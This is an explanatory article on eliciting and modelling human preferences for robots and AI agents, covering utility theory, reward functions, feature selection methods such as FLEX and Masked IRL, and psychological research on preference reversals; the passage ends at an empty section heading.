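# Eliciting complex human preferences for robots and AI agents, and representing uncertainty about them

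## Preferences, rewards and the task of eliciting them

Preference elicitation is the task of finding out what a person wants, in enough detail that another person or a machine can act on it. The field began with human advisers and their clients, and now also covers robots and AI agents, meaning software that chooses its own actions on a person's behalf, such as moving a robot arm or arranging travel. Such an agent needs a preference model, which is a formal description of how the person ranks outcomes or behaviours, usually a function that gives each one a score. Instructions alone rarely provide one. Someone who asks for a cup of coffee doesn't add that it should be kept away from the laptop on the table, and wouldn't want to have to.

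An engineer could write the scores by hand. Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, warns that this goes wrong even for domain experts, and Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls it extremely challenging when the task and environment are complex. Both prefer to have the machine learn the scores from people. But human input is ambiguous and noisy, so the learned model is uncertain, and an agent that ignores this uncertainty will act when it should ask. The agent can instead keep several candidate models, assign a probability to each, and ask the person questions that help distinguish between them.

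A small example can illustrate most of these ideas. A robot has to bring coffee across a room by one of two routes. Route A is short but passes close to a laptop, while Route B is long but stays clear of it. The robot has two hypotheses, that the person cares about the laptop (H1) or that the person cares about speed (H2). Each route has a score, called its reward, under each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Reward of route A | Reward of route B | Starting probability |
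|---|---|---|---|
| H1: the person cares about the laptop | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| H2: the person cares about speed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The case is simplified but plausible. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a real robot arm learns from a simulated human to avoid passing above a laptop and to carry a cup upright. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates an arm carrying a coffee cup across a workspace with a laptop and a person in it.

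### Preference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". Liking coffee better than tea is a preference in this sense, but simply liking coffee is not. A preference relation collects all such comparisons over a set of options. Its basic symbol is ≽, and X ≽ Y means that the person finds X at least as good as Y (weak preference). If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, the person strictly prefers X. If both hold, the person is indifferent.

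Theorists usually require the preference relation to be complete, meaning that the person can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that whoever finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, also finds X at least as good as Z. The usual argument for transitivity concerns a stamp collector whose preferences run in a circle and who will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. A dealer can keep trading her the same stamps for ever and collect ten cents each time. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for the next swap, and preferences that violate transitivity can seem reasonable. In a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so a drinker might well be indifferent between every adjacent pair and still strictly prefer the first cup to the last.

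A utility function u represents the preference relation by assigning each option a number, so that u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y. The numbers only need to preserve the order of the options. Collins, writing on behavioural economics, gives the example of a person who likes bananas best, then oranges, then apples, with scores of 3, 2 and 1. Scores of 300, 2 and 1 would represent the same ranking equally well.

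A ranking of outcomes is enough for choices between sure things, but the coffee robot faces risk. The short route gets the cup there sooner, with some chance of a spill on the keyboard. Ranking "fast", "slow" and "ruined laptop" doesn't tell us how much risk is worth taking to save time. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in 1944 by considering preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The notation pL + (1−p)N means the gamble that gives lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise. Their theorem rests on four axioms, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out with everyday examples.

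- Completeness: for any lotteries L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. Indifference counts as a judgment. Having no view at all does not.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Independence: L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N, for every N and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
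- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between M and the gamble pL + (1−p)N. A person who would like the coffee sooner, but would refuse any chance of a ruined laptop to get it, however tiny, breaks this axiom.

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function that ranks lotteries as the person does and assigns each lottery the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A person who meets the axioms therefore chooses as if maximising expected utility, but this implies nothing about how the person actually thinks. Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and derived preferences from it, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences and constructed a utility function to represent them.

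The utility function is also unique up to positive affine transformations. If u fits a person's preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The scale and the zero point are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the fruit scores 3, 2 and 1 are read as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the person is indifferent between an orange and a fair coin toss for a banana or an apple, since the toss averages 2. With 300, 2 and 1, the toss averages 150.5 and the person prefers it, so the two sets of scores now represent different preferences. Multiplying the first set by ten and adding five gives 35, 25 and 15; the toss then averages 25, and the person is still indifferent.

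If H1 were the only hypothesis in the coffee case, its rewards of 0 and 2 could just as well be 10 and 14. With two hypotheses, the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter. A gap of 2 under H1 and a gap of 1 under H2 mean that the person has twice as much at stake if H1 is true. The theorem does not justify that comparison, just as it does not justify adding up the utilities of two different people, so the example assumes a common scale.

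### From utility to reward

Reward functions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. The agent receives a number after each step and learns to maximize the expected total. A utility function describes a person's preferences by scoring whole outcomes, whereas a reward function is a target that designers give to a machine, usually by scoring individual steps. When the machine acts for someone, its reward function also serves as its model of what that person values, so how well it serves them depends on how closely the model matches their actual values.

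Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. Bowling and colleagues worked out what must be true of a person's preferences for this to hold. Given the four axioms, the reward for each new step can be defined as the change in utility that the step brings, so that the running total tracks the utility. But that change may depend on everything that happened before, so computing it requires remembering the whole history. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In its simplest form, this axiom says that, given two equally likely histories, the person must not care which one has a given extra step added at its start.

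Adding up rewards step by step can fail to capture some preferences. Suppose someone doesn't mind one pass over the laptop but minds a second. If a single pass earns a reward of 0, two identical passes also add up to 0, so the total doesn't reflect the person's objection to the second pass. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, showing that summed rewards suffice only when preferences satisfy an additivity axiom as well as von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. It also warns that a reward function inferred from someone's behaviour may work poorly if nobody has checked whether that person's preferences are additive in this way.

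One way round the difficulty is to score the whole course of behaviour at once. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a function from complete courses of behaviour to real numbers can express preferences over lotteries of finitely many such courses if and only if those preferences satisfy the four axioms. This removes the problem of memory, but the preferences must still be complete. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can therefore encode only goals that leave no room for incomparable or incommensurable values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, whereas a single score must rank the two or treat them as equal.

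### Trajectories, features and weights

A complete course of behaviour is called a trajectory, written ξ (the Greek letter xi). Bıyık defines it as the sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end: where everything is, what the robot does, where everything is next, and so on. Even a short movement takes a lot of data to describe. In the simulations by Merker and colleagues, each trajectory has 21 waypoints, and each waypoint records the arm's configuration and the position and rotation of every joint.

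Nobody has preferences about joint 4 at waypoint 13. People care about a few aspects of the movement, and a feature is a measurable version of such an aspect. For the coffee task Merker and colleagues use four that matter: horizontal distance to the laptop, height above the table, horizontal distance to the person, and how upright the cup stays. They also scatter an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker around the workspace as distractors, whose true importance is zero. The function φ (phi) takes a trajectory and returns its list of feature values. The most common reward function multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results:

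R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + w_kφ_k(ξ)

The weights w determine how much each feature counts and in which direction. This is the linear reward, and *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses the same form. Once the features are chosen, learning what someone wants means learning k numbers. Richer forms, including neural networks, require learning many more. Merker and colleagues also require the weight vector to have a length of at most 1, which limits its otherwise arbitrary scale.

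The coffee example has this form, with two features, clearance from the laptop and speed. Suppose route A has the values (0, 1), meaning no clearance and full speed, and route B has the values (1, 0). H1 is the weight list (2, 0), so route B earns 2×1 + 0×0 = 2 and route A earns 2×0 + 0×1 = 0, as in the table. H2 is the weight list (0, 1), so A earns 1 and B earns 0.

The example leaves out other possible weights. Someone with weights (1, 1) would be indifferent between the routes, and someone with (2, 1) would favour B while still minding the delay. The agent's hypothesis space is the set of preference models it considers possible. In this example the space has two members, but a working system would usually allow a continuous range of weights.

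### Belief and evidence

The agent's uncertainty is a probability distribution over the hypothesis space. Before a given piece of evidence the distribution is the prior, P(w); afterwards it is the posterior, P(w | D), where D stands for the evidence. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(w | D) = P(D | w) P(w) / P(D)

The likelihood, P(D | w), is the probability of seeing this evidence if the person's weights were w. Dividing by P(D), the overall probability of the evidence, makes the posterior add up to 1. Suppose the robot had seen the person slide the laptop away from a glass of water before setting off, and that people do this 60% of the time if H1 is true and 20% of the time if H2 is. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for H1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for H2. Dividing each by their sum, 0.4, gives 0.75 for H1 and 0.25 for H2, so the robot now favours H1 but has not ruled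 out H2.

Each posterior serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence. Bıyık first has a person demonstrate the task by steering the robot's arm, then refines the resulting distribution using the person's choices among trajectories that the robot shows. The likelihoods of the separate choices multiply if each choice depends only on the current question and the person's weights. That assumption fails when someone gets tired or works out what she wants halfway through. The likelihoods themselves require a response model, which is an assumption about how likely each human answer or action is given the person's preferences, such as the crude one behind the 60% and 20% above.

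### From interviews to reward models

Decision analysts were eliciting utility functions long before anyone needed them for robots. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) describes how to do this through an interview, which requires care from the analyst and patience from the client. The analyst lists the attributes that matter to the client, asks how much of one the client would give up for more of another, and looks for the guaranteed outcomes that the client values as much as particular gambles. The analyst then combines the answers into a utility function over all the attributes.

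Reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) does the reverse, inferring from observed optimal behaviour a reward function that would explain it, without asking anyone about their preferences. The paper gives three algorithms, the most realistic of which needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which remains a problem in the field. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to select one that makes the observed behaviour stand out as far as possible from the alternatives.

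Inverse reinforcement learning needs good demonstrations, but people struggle to steer a robot arm with many joints or to show an aggressive driving manoeuvre. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare two trajectories instead. A learned reward function depends strongly on the environments and trajectories used in training, so their system constructed its own questions, choosing each pair of trajectories to eliminate as much as possible of the space of candidate reward functions. In a driving simulation, it reached the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose or construct their questions in this way. They then ran a study with real users.

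Developers of language models then used comparisons on a far larger scale. Human raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. The features are now implicit in the network, and the usual set-up no longer includes a probability distribution over possible scorings. The reward model gives each answer a single number, which doesn't show how many other scorings would have fitted the same comparisons.

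Every method requires someone to build a model of the person's preferences, choosing features and a functional form that can represent what the person cares about. The agent also needs to represent its uncertainty about that model and ask about it without annoying the person. For the coffee robot, that means working out whether laptop clearance and speed are the right features, whether 0.5 is a sensible starting probability, and whether the choice of route is worth an interruption.

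## Why a model of many-sided preferences is hard to write down

Two routes and two hypotheses fit in a small table, but the possible outcomes of a realistic errand don't. Suppose a robot's owner cares about ten features, which decision analysts call attributes, of how it fetches things, such as how fast it moves, how close it comes to the laptop, how full it fills the cup, and how much noise it makes. If each attribute has five levels, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, possible outcomes. A person who scored one every ten seconds without a break would need a little over three years.

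*Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) points out that a utility function over N outcomes has N − 2 free numbers, because its zero and scale are arbitrary. With 9,765,625 outcomes, that leaves 9,765,623 numbers to find. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't reduce this count, because they guarantee that a utility function exists but don't restrict the score of any outcome. Learning the preferences from a feasible number of answers requires assuming that they have structure, and each kind of structure rules out some preferences that a real person might have.

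### Adding up separate attributes

The simplest assumption is that every attribute earns its own score and the total is their sum:

u(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₀(x₁₀)

With five levels per attribute, this additive utility needs only 50 scores. One level of each attribute can be set to 0 without changing any preference, which leaves 40, and fixing the scale leaves 39. The linear reward is more restrictive. It has one weight per feature, which leaves nine free numbers once the scale is fixed, and each feature's contribution must follow a straight line. Moving the cup from 5 to 10 centimetres away from the laptop would count as much as moving it from 105 to 110, whereas an additive utility can let the benefit level off with distance.

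The additive form assumes additive independence, which Bacchus and Grove define in terms of gambles. A person's preferences between gambles must depend only on how likely each level of each attribute is, taken separately, and not on which levels occur together. Their counterexample is someone who values health and wealth. Being both healthy and wealthy scores 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. A gamble that makes all four combinations equally likely averages 2, while a gamble with an even chance of both or neither averages 2.5. Each gamble gives a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so an additive utility would rate them equally, yet this person prefers the second because money is worth more to her when she is well enough to enjoy it.

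The coffee robot has the same problem once cups can have lids. Suppose H1 is true of the owner, so that carrying an open cup along route A, past the laptop, earns 0 and route B earns 2. A lid keeps the laptop safe on either route, so let both routes earn 2 with a lid. Now suppose a coin flip decides both the lid and the route. If heads means a lid and route A, and tails means no lid and route B, the average is 2. If heads means a lid and route B, and tails means no lid and route A, the average is 1, because the robot carries an open cup past the laptop half the time. Both arrangements use a lid half the time and route A half the time, so any additive utility gives them the same average.

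Bacchus and Grove also describe a weaker condition, utility independence, under which a person's preferences among gambles on some attributes stay the same at every level of the others. Health and wealth meet it, since the person wants a better chance of health whether she is rich or poor. If every group of attributes meets it, the utility is either a sum of single-attribute functions or a product of them plus a constant. The health and wealth scores have the product form: they equal 2(h + ½)(w + 1) − 1, where h and w are 1 for yes and 0 for no. For ten attributes with five levels each, the product form needs only one more free number than the sum. The preferences in the lid example fail even this weaker condition, because putting the lid on turns a firm preference between the routes into indifference.

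### Small groups that overlap

A generalized additive utility keeps the sum but lets each term depend on a small group of attributes, and the groups may overlap. Suppose the owner cares about how full the cup is, how fast the robot moves and how soon her meeting starts. A full cup makes speed risky and an imminent meeting makes speed valuable. Once the speed is fixed, though, the fullness of the cup has no bearing on how much the meeting matters. Her utility can then take this form:

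u = f(fullness, speed) + g(speed, urgency)

With ten five-level attributes, each interacting pair adds 4 × 4 = 16 free numbers to the basic 39. If the attributes form a chain in which only neighbours interact, the total is 183. If all 45 pairs may interact, it is 759, which would take many questions to elicit but is still far below nine million. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) notes that the generalized additive form ranges from the simple additive model to a "flat" one with no internal structure, in which a single group contains every attribute.

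Someone still has to decide which attributes interact. Bacchus and Grove proved that a graph can record these interactions exactly for any utility function, with a dot for each attribute and a line between each pair that interacts. An analyst can use the graph to identify the groups. Most people find it easier to judge whether fullness and urgency interact than to put a number on either.

The numbers inside the groups are harder to interpret than those in an additive model. If we add 5 to every entry of f in which the robot moves fast and subtract 5 from every such entry of g, both tables change, but the totals and therefore the preferences stay the same. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) describes this as utility flowing from one term to the next through a shared attribute, which means that the same preferences can be split in infinitely many ways. Asking the owner how good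 "full and fast" is on its own would therefore be pointless. The paper instead uses a theorem that expresses the utility of any outcome in terms of certain key outcomes, which a person can judge because they are complete situations.

### Conditional preferences without numbers

Many people can say what they'd like in a given situation but can't score it. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) designed the model in *CP-nets* around such statements. For each attribute, the person names the other attributes that affect her preference about it, called its parents. She then ranks the attribute's levels for each combination of its parents' levels. Each ranking holds *ceteris paribus*, or other things being equal. Someone who says that a round table is better than a square one is comparing tables of much the same size, wood and price, not claiming that every round table beats every square one.

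In their dinner example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish and red with the vegetables. Her choice of wine depends on the soup, so soup is the parent of wine, and three short rankings describe all her preferences. Because she prefers fish soup whatever the wine, the rankings also imply that fish soup with the wrong wine is better than vegetable soup with the right one, though she didn't say so outright. In a second example, someone dressing for the evening prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers, and wants a red shirt if the two match and a white shirt if they don't. An additive utility can't express this, because the preferred shirt colour depends on the combination of jacket and trousers.

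A CP-net can easily express a preference for staying clear of the laptop when there is no lid and taking the short route when there is one. The original choice between routes is harder to handle. Suppose the owner prefers more clearance to less and more speed to less, other things being equal. Route A offers only speed and route B only clearance, so other things are not equal, and the CP-net doesn't rank the two. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that such statements don't specify trade-offs, and they leave risk out of the model.

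If the parent links don't run in a circle, the program can find the best outcome quickly by settling the attributes with no parents first and working down from there. If the diner also prefers meat to fish as a main course and doesn't want two fish courses, the program picks meat, then fish soup, then white wine. Comparing two arbitrary outcomes can take much longer, because getting from one to the other may require a long chain of single changes. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that finding the best outcome takes linear time, while the comparison is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of attributes grows. This is a problem for a robot, which often has to choose between two imperfect outcomes because the ideal one is unavailable.

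### Neural reward functions

A neural network doesn't need a list of which features interact. It takes in numbers that describe the scene, passes them through layers of adjustable weights and produces a score. With enough weights, it can approximate almost any pattern of interaction, including ones nobody thought to mention.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that networks learning from raw descriptions of the scene need many demonstrations, or they learn accidental regularities. Comparisons don't solve this, because a choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit of information, and learning a single reward function often takes thousands of comparisons. The network is also hard to check. An engineer can look at a linear weight that rewards closeness to the laptop and see that its sign is wrong, but a weight in the third layer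 of a network has no such meaning. It is even harder to attach probabilities to all of a network's weights than to nine.

| Form of the model | What has to be learned for ten five-level attributes | What it can't express | How readable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | 9 numbers | Curves and interactions | Each weight has a plain meaning |
| Additive utility | 39 numbers | Interactions | One curve for each attribute |
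| Generalized additive utility, all pairs | 759 numbers | Interactions that need three or more attributes at once | Totals have a meaning, single terms don't |
| CP-net, at most one parent each | Up to 46 rankings | Most trade-offs, and attitudes to risk | Close to what people say |
| Neural reward | Often thousands of weights or more | Very little | Hardly readable |

### Which features matter at all

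All of these except the network start from a list of attributes, and even the network depends on the inputs its designers give it. The list may be wrong, because an engineer who writes it by hand can leave something out. If it omits distance to the laptop, for example, the robot can't learn to keep away from the laptop.

Listing everything in the room causes problems too. Suppose someone steers the arm around the laptop and happens to pass close to a bowl. If the list includes the distances to both, the demonstration fits "avoid the laptop" and "stay near the bowl" equally well. More demonstrations would separate the two, but people won't give many, so each irrelevant feature adds another way for the robot to learn the wrong preference.

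Researchers have tried learning the features from people. In work that Hwang and colleagues cite, Andreea Bobu, a roboticist at MIT, and colleagues learn features separately from the reward that uses them. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) addresses features whose importance changes with the situation, using simulated tasks such as a robot arm carrying a utensil near a stove and a person. The method learns "calibrated" features, which already include the effect of context, so the reward can be a plain weighted sum of them. The same approach would let the additive model handle the cup's lid. Replacing "clearance from the laptop" with "clearance from the laptop while the cup is open" would put the interaction inside the feature, but someone would still have to discover that this is the right feature.

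Language is a shortcut because people can name some of what they care about. But what matters in a task depends on the user, and Peng, Bobu and colleagues warn in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* that it may be hard to describe or impossible to list in full. A language model can supply some of what people leave out. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces ALGAE, a method that alternates between two steps: a language model proposes a feature that would help explain the demonstrations so far, and inverse reinforcement learning then assigns the features' weights. ALGAE can detect that a feature is missing and define one without asking anybody, but it only ever adds features, so the list keeps growing.

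### FLEX: editing the list of features by talking

FLEX, introduced by Lee, Dennler and colleagues (2026) in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, also lets the robot widen and remove features. It uses a linear reward, where a person's typed corrections determine which features are included and demonstrations determine their weights.

The language model GPT-4o processes each correction in three steps. In ADD, it checks whether the existing features already account for what the person said. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it, so "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" produces a measure of distance to the laptop. In GENERALIZE, it states the purpose behind the correction and widens any feature that serves this purpose, so distance to the laptop becomes distance to electronic objects. In MASK, it goes through the features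 one at a time and drops those it marks as unnecessary. The test in the paper is relevance, so a bowl can be dropped even when it is in full view. OKdiario's *Le pidieron a un brazo robótico virtual que no derramara el café* instead describes MASK as the robot's vision clearing away objects that have left the scene. According to OKdiario, the whole process takes about five seconds.

Dennler says in Infobae's *El MIT desarrolló un sistema que permite a los robots entender* (2026) that the widening works because language models were trained on countless accounts of people ruining phones and computers with liquid. The experiments also made the task easier by giving GPT-4o a written list of properties for every simulated object and instructing it to use only those. The laptop's properties were "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic". GPT-4o had to pick out "electronic", rather than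 "metal", as the property that mattered, but it didn't have to recognise the laptop through a camera or invent the category.

The first test used a nine-by-nine grid. In one version, the robot crosses a kitchen with a stove, a kettle and a fridge, and the correction is "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The robot should learn to avoid hot things and stop taking the fridge into account. Lee and colleagues set up seven scenarios, one for each combination of three possible edits, and scored the robot's behaviour from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. When all three edits were needed, FLEX scored 0.99 and ALGAE 0.69. Press reports quoted these two figures, which come from only one of the seven scenarios. When the robot only had to add a feature, both methods scored 1.00. FLEX's lowest score was 0.91, when it only had to generalise.

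Splitting the edit into steps also seems to matter. A version that asked GPT-4o for the whole new list at once scored 0.99 in one scenario and 0.64 in the simplest one, with no obvious way to predict whether it would score high or low.

Lee and colleagues also ran each step separately 105 times and counted mistakes. ADD went wrong in 8.6% of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If those errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error. The high scores on the main test suggest either that many of the errors do little harm or that the harmful ones didn't come up in its only five random layouts. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and a newer model might make fewer mistakes.

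A second simulation had a robot arm carry coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball through five rounds of corrections while the surroundings changed. In the coffee sequence, the user first tells the robot to go near a bowl, wrongly thinking that the bowl matters. In the second round a laptop appears and the user mentions it, and in the third she tells the robot to ignore the bowl. In the fourth, a phone lies so close to the laptop that avoiding one means avoiding both, so the user sees nothing wrong. When the laptop is gone in the fifth round, a robot that has learned only about laptops carries the coffee over the phone. Its correct behaviour in the fourth round was therefore no evidence that it had the right features. FLEX generally learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as their lists filled up.

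Twelve people then typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX above ALGAE on doing the task, understanding what they meant and leaving alone things they hadn't asked it to change. Compared with a method that starts from an exhaustive list and removes items, FLEX had a statistically significant lead only on understanding. Ease of use didn't differ significantly between FLEX and either method. The researchers ran this study in simulation because some of the competing methods made the arm move erratically. They later combined the typed corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward.

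A larger reservation is that the participants were conveying preferences the researchers had assigned to each task, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, rather than their own. These preferences were all common sense, so GPT-4o was likely to guess them correctly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If an owner worries about her laptop because of an unsaved document but doesn't mind what happens to her old phone, the robot would still steer around the phone. FLEX also ignores information about degree. If the owner says "stay even further away", the robot learns only that the laptop matters, which it already knew.

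### Masked IRL: telling a network what to ignore

Masked IRL instead starts with a neural reward function and addresses the problem of how much data it needs. Hwang and colleagues, also in Bobu's laboratory, studied a robot arm handing over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe the scene at each moment, twelve for the gripper's position and rotation and seven for the locations of the person, laptop and table. One network learns to score scenes for many users, with the user's instruction as an additional input.

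For each demonstration and the instruction that goes with it, GPT-4o marks every one of the nineteen numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). Given "Stay away from the laptop", it should keep the positions of the gripper and the laptop and mark everything else 0. The obvious next step would be to delete the irrelevant numbers, but then one wrong mark would hide something the network needs. Hwang and colleagues train the network to ignore them instead. During training they add random noise to each irrelevant number and penalise the network if its score changes:

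total loss = (misfit to the demonstrations) + λ × (change in score when irrelevant numbers change)

The constant λ sets the weight of the second part. Because a bad mark leads to a penalty rather than a deletion, the demonstrations can still outweigh it.

Vague instructions, such as "Stay away" with no object named, require an extra step. A second language model, GPT-5, receives the instruction, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrator made a detour around the laptop, comparing the two paths shows that "away" meant away from the laptop. When several interpretations fit, GPT-5 returns all of them.

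The simulated users cared about up to five things, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug, and each could count for, against or not at all. That makes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible users, excluding the one who cares about nothing. Hwang and colleagues measured how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two trajectories. Masked IRL did well with as few as five demonstrations per user. A network given the instructions but no masks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it. MIT's aerospace department reports a gain of up to 15% in correctly identified preferences. Deleting the irrelevant numbers outright worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from GPT-4o.

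With clear instructions, GPT-4o's masks included all the relevant numbers, but about a fifth of the numbers they marked as relevant didn't matter. With vague instructions, nearly half didn't matter. Clarifying the instruction first lowered that share to about 30%, but the share of relevant numbers it found also fell, from 91% to 88%. GPT-5's clarifications included the right one 76.4% of the time, even in an easy setting with six possible preferences and only one thing that mattered in each.

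Hwang and colleagues tested the networks trained in simulation on a real arm, without further training. Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences by guiding the arm by hand. The study measured regret, which is how much worse the chosen trajectory is than the best one available. Regret was 44.8% lower with GPT-4o's masks than for the network without masks, and 59.4% lower with perfect masks. As in the FLEX study, the demonstrators were acting out preferences they had been given. Nobody has yet shown that either system can find out what matters to people who are using a robot for their own everyday tasks, such as getting coffee.

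Both systems also commit early to a single answer from GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues define a probability distribution over possible feature lists, but FLEX never computes it and instead treats GPT-4o's answer as the most probable list. In Masked IRL, each mark is a 0 or a 1, so it cannot record that GPT-4o's answer about the laptop was highly uncertain. Hwang and colleagues list uncertainty about the masks as future work.

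## Whether people have settled preferences to report

The FLEX researchers told their participants what to want, but a robot's owner may never have thought about how close a cup of coffee should come to her laptop. If the robot asks, she will probably give an answer, and the robot will use Bayes' rule to compute a posterior from it even if she had no view before it asked. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found many cases in which people's answers depend on how the question is asked.

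### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the "P bet" gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, an average of $3.95. The "$ bet" gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, an average of $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet in each pair that they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who prefers the P bet should ask more for it than for the $ bet.

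The students chose the P bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the $ bet. This mismatch is called a preference reversal. The opposite mismatch, choosing the $ bet but putting a higher price on the P bet, was rare.

| Experiment | Chose the P bet, priced the $ bet higher | Chose the $ bet, priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
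| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real winnings | 56% | 11% |

Students in the first experiment rated how strongly they felt about each choice. They felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others, so the contradictions were not just cases where they had little preference either way.

Random slips can't explain the pattern either. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which a student truly favours the P bet with probability p in both tasks, but sometimes reports the opposite by mistake. Under this model, p(1 − p) can be calculated from the observed frequencies. It can't exceed 0.25 for any probability, yet the calculated value was higher in all three experiments. Even at p = 0.5, where the model comes closest to the data, the two kinds of mismatch would be equally common.

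Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price bets differently from how they choose between them. To name a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually too little, which inflates the price of the $ bet, the one with the larger but less likely win. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In the third experiment, one student chose a likely win of 400 points over an unlikely win of 1,600 three times in a row. When asked for prices, he said 400 each time for the likely win, and 500, 650 and 550 for the unlikely one. A dealer could sell him the unlikely bet for 550, swap it for the one he prefers, buy that back for 400, and have both bets back plus 150 points.

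In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. Economists were sceptical. According to Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that psychologists had run the experiments, but they still got reversals. A later study that Slovic co-wrote put the usual rate at 40 to 50% and traced nearly two-thirds of the reversals to people overpricing the $ bet. In another, the rate fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were non-monetary, such as a cinema pass or a dinner for two, and so gave people no dollar figure to start from.

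Reversals become less common under some conditions. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman let people watch the lotteries being played beforehand, which reduced the usual kind of reversal but left it more common than the opposite kind. Slovic reports that two teams finally eliminated reversals in experimental markets by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

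In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) had people choose repeatedly between a bet and various sums of money. They took the sum at which a person would pick the bet half the time as the bet's value to that person. These values mostly agreed with the person's direct choices between bets. Only 7 to 10% of participants still showed the classic reversal pattern, and the discrepancies were small. When the same people stated their values directly, the usual strong pattern returned.

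People's choices were largely consistent with each other, and so were their prices, so it would be wrong to conclude that they answer at random or want nothing in particular. The mistake is to treat both as reports of a single utility function. A robot that asks its owner to choose between routes, and later to put a price on her laptop's safety, could combine the answers into a confident posterior that describes neither her choices nor her prices.

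### Framing and construction

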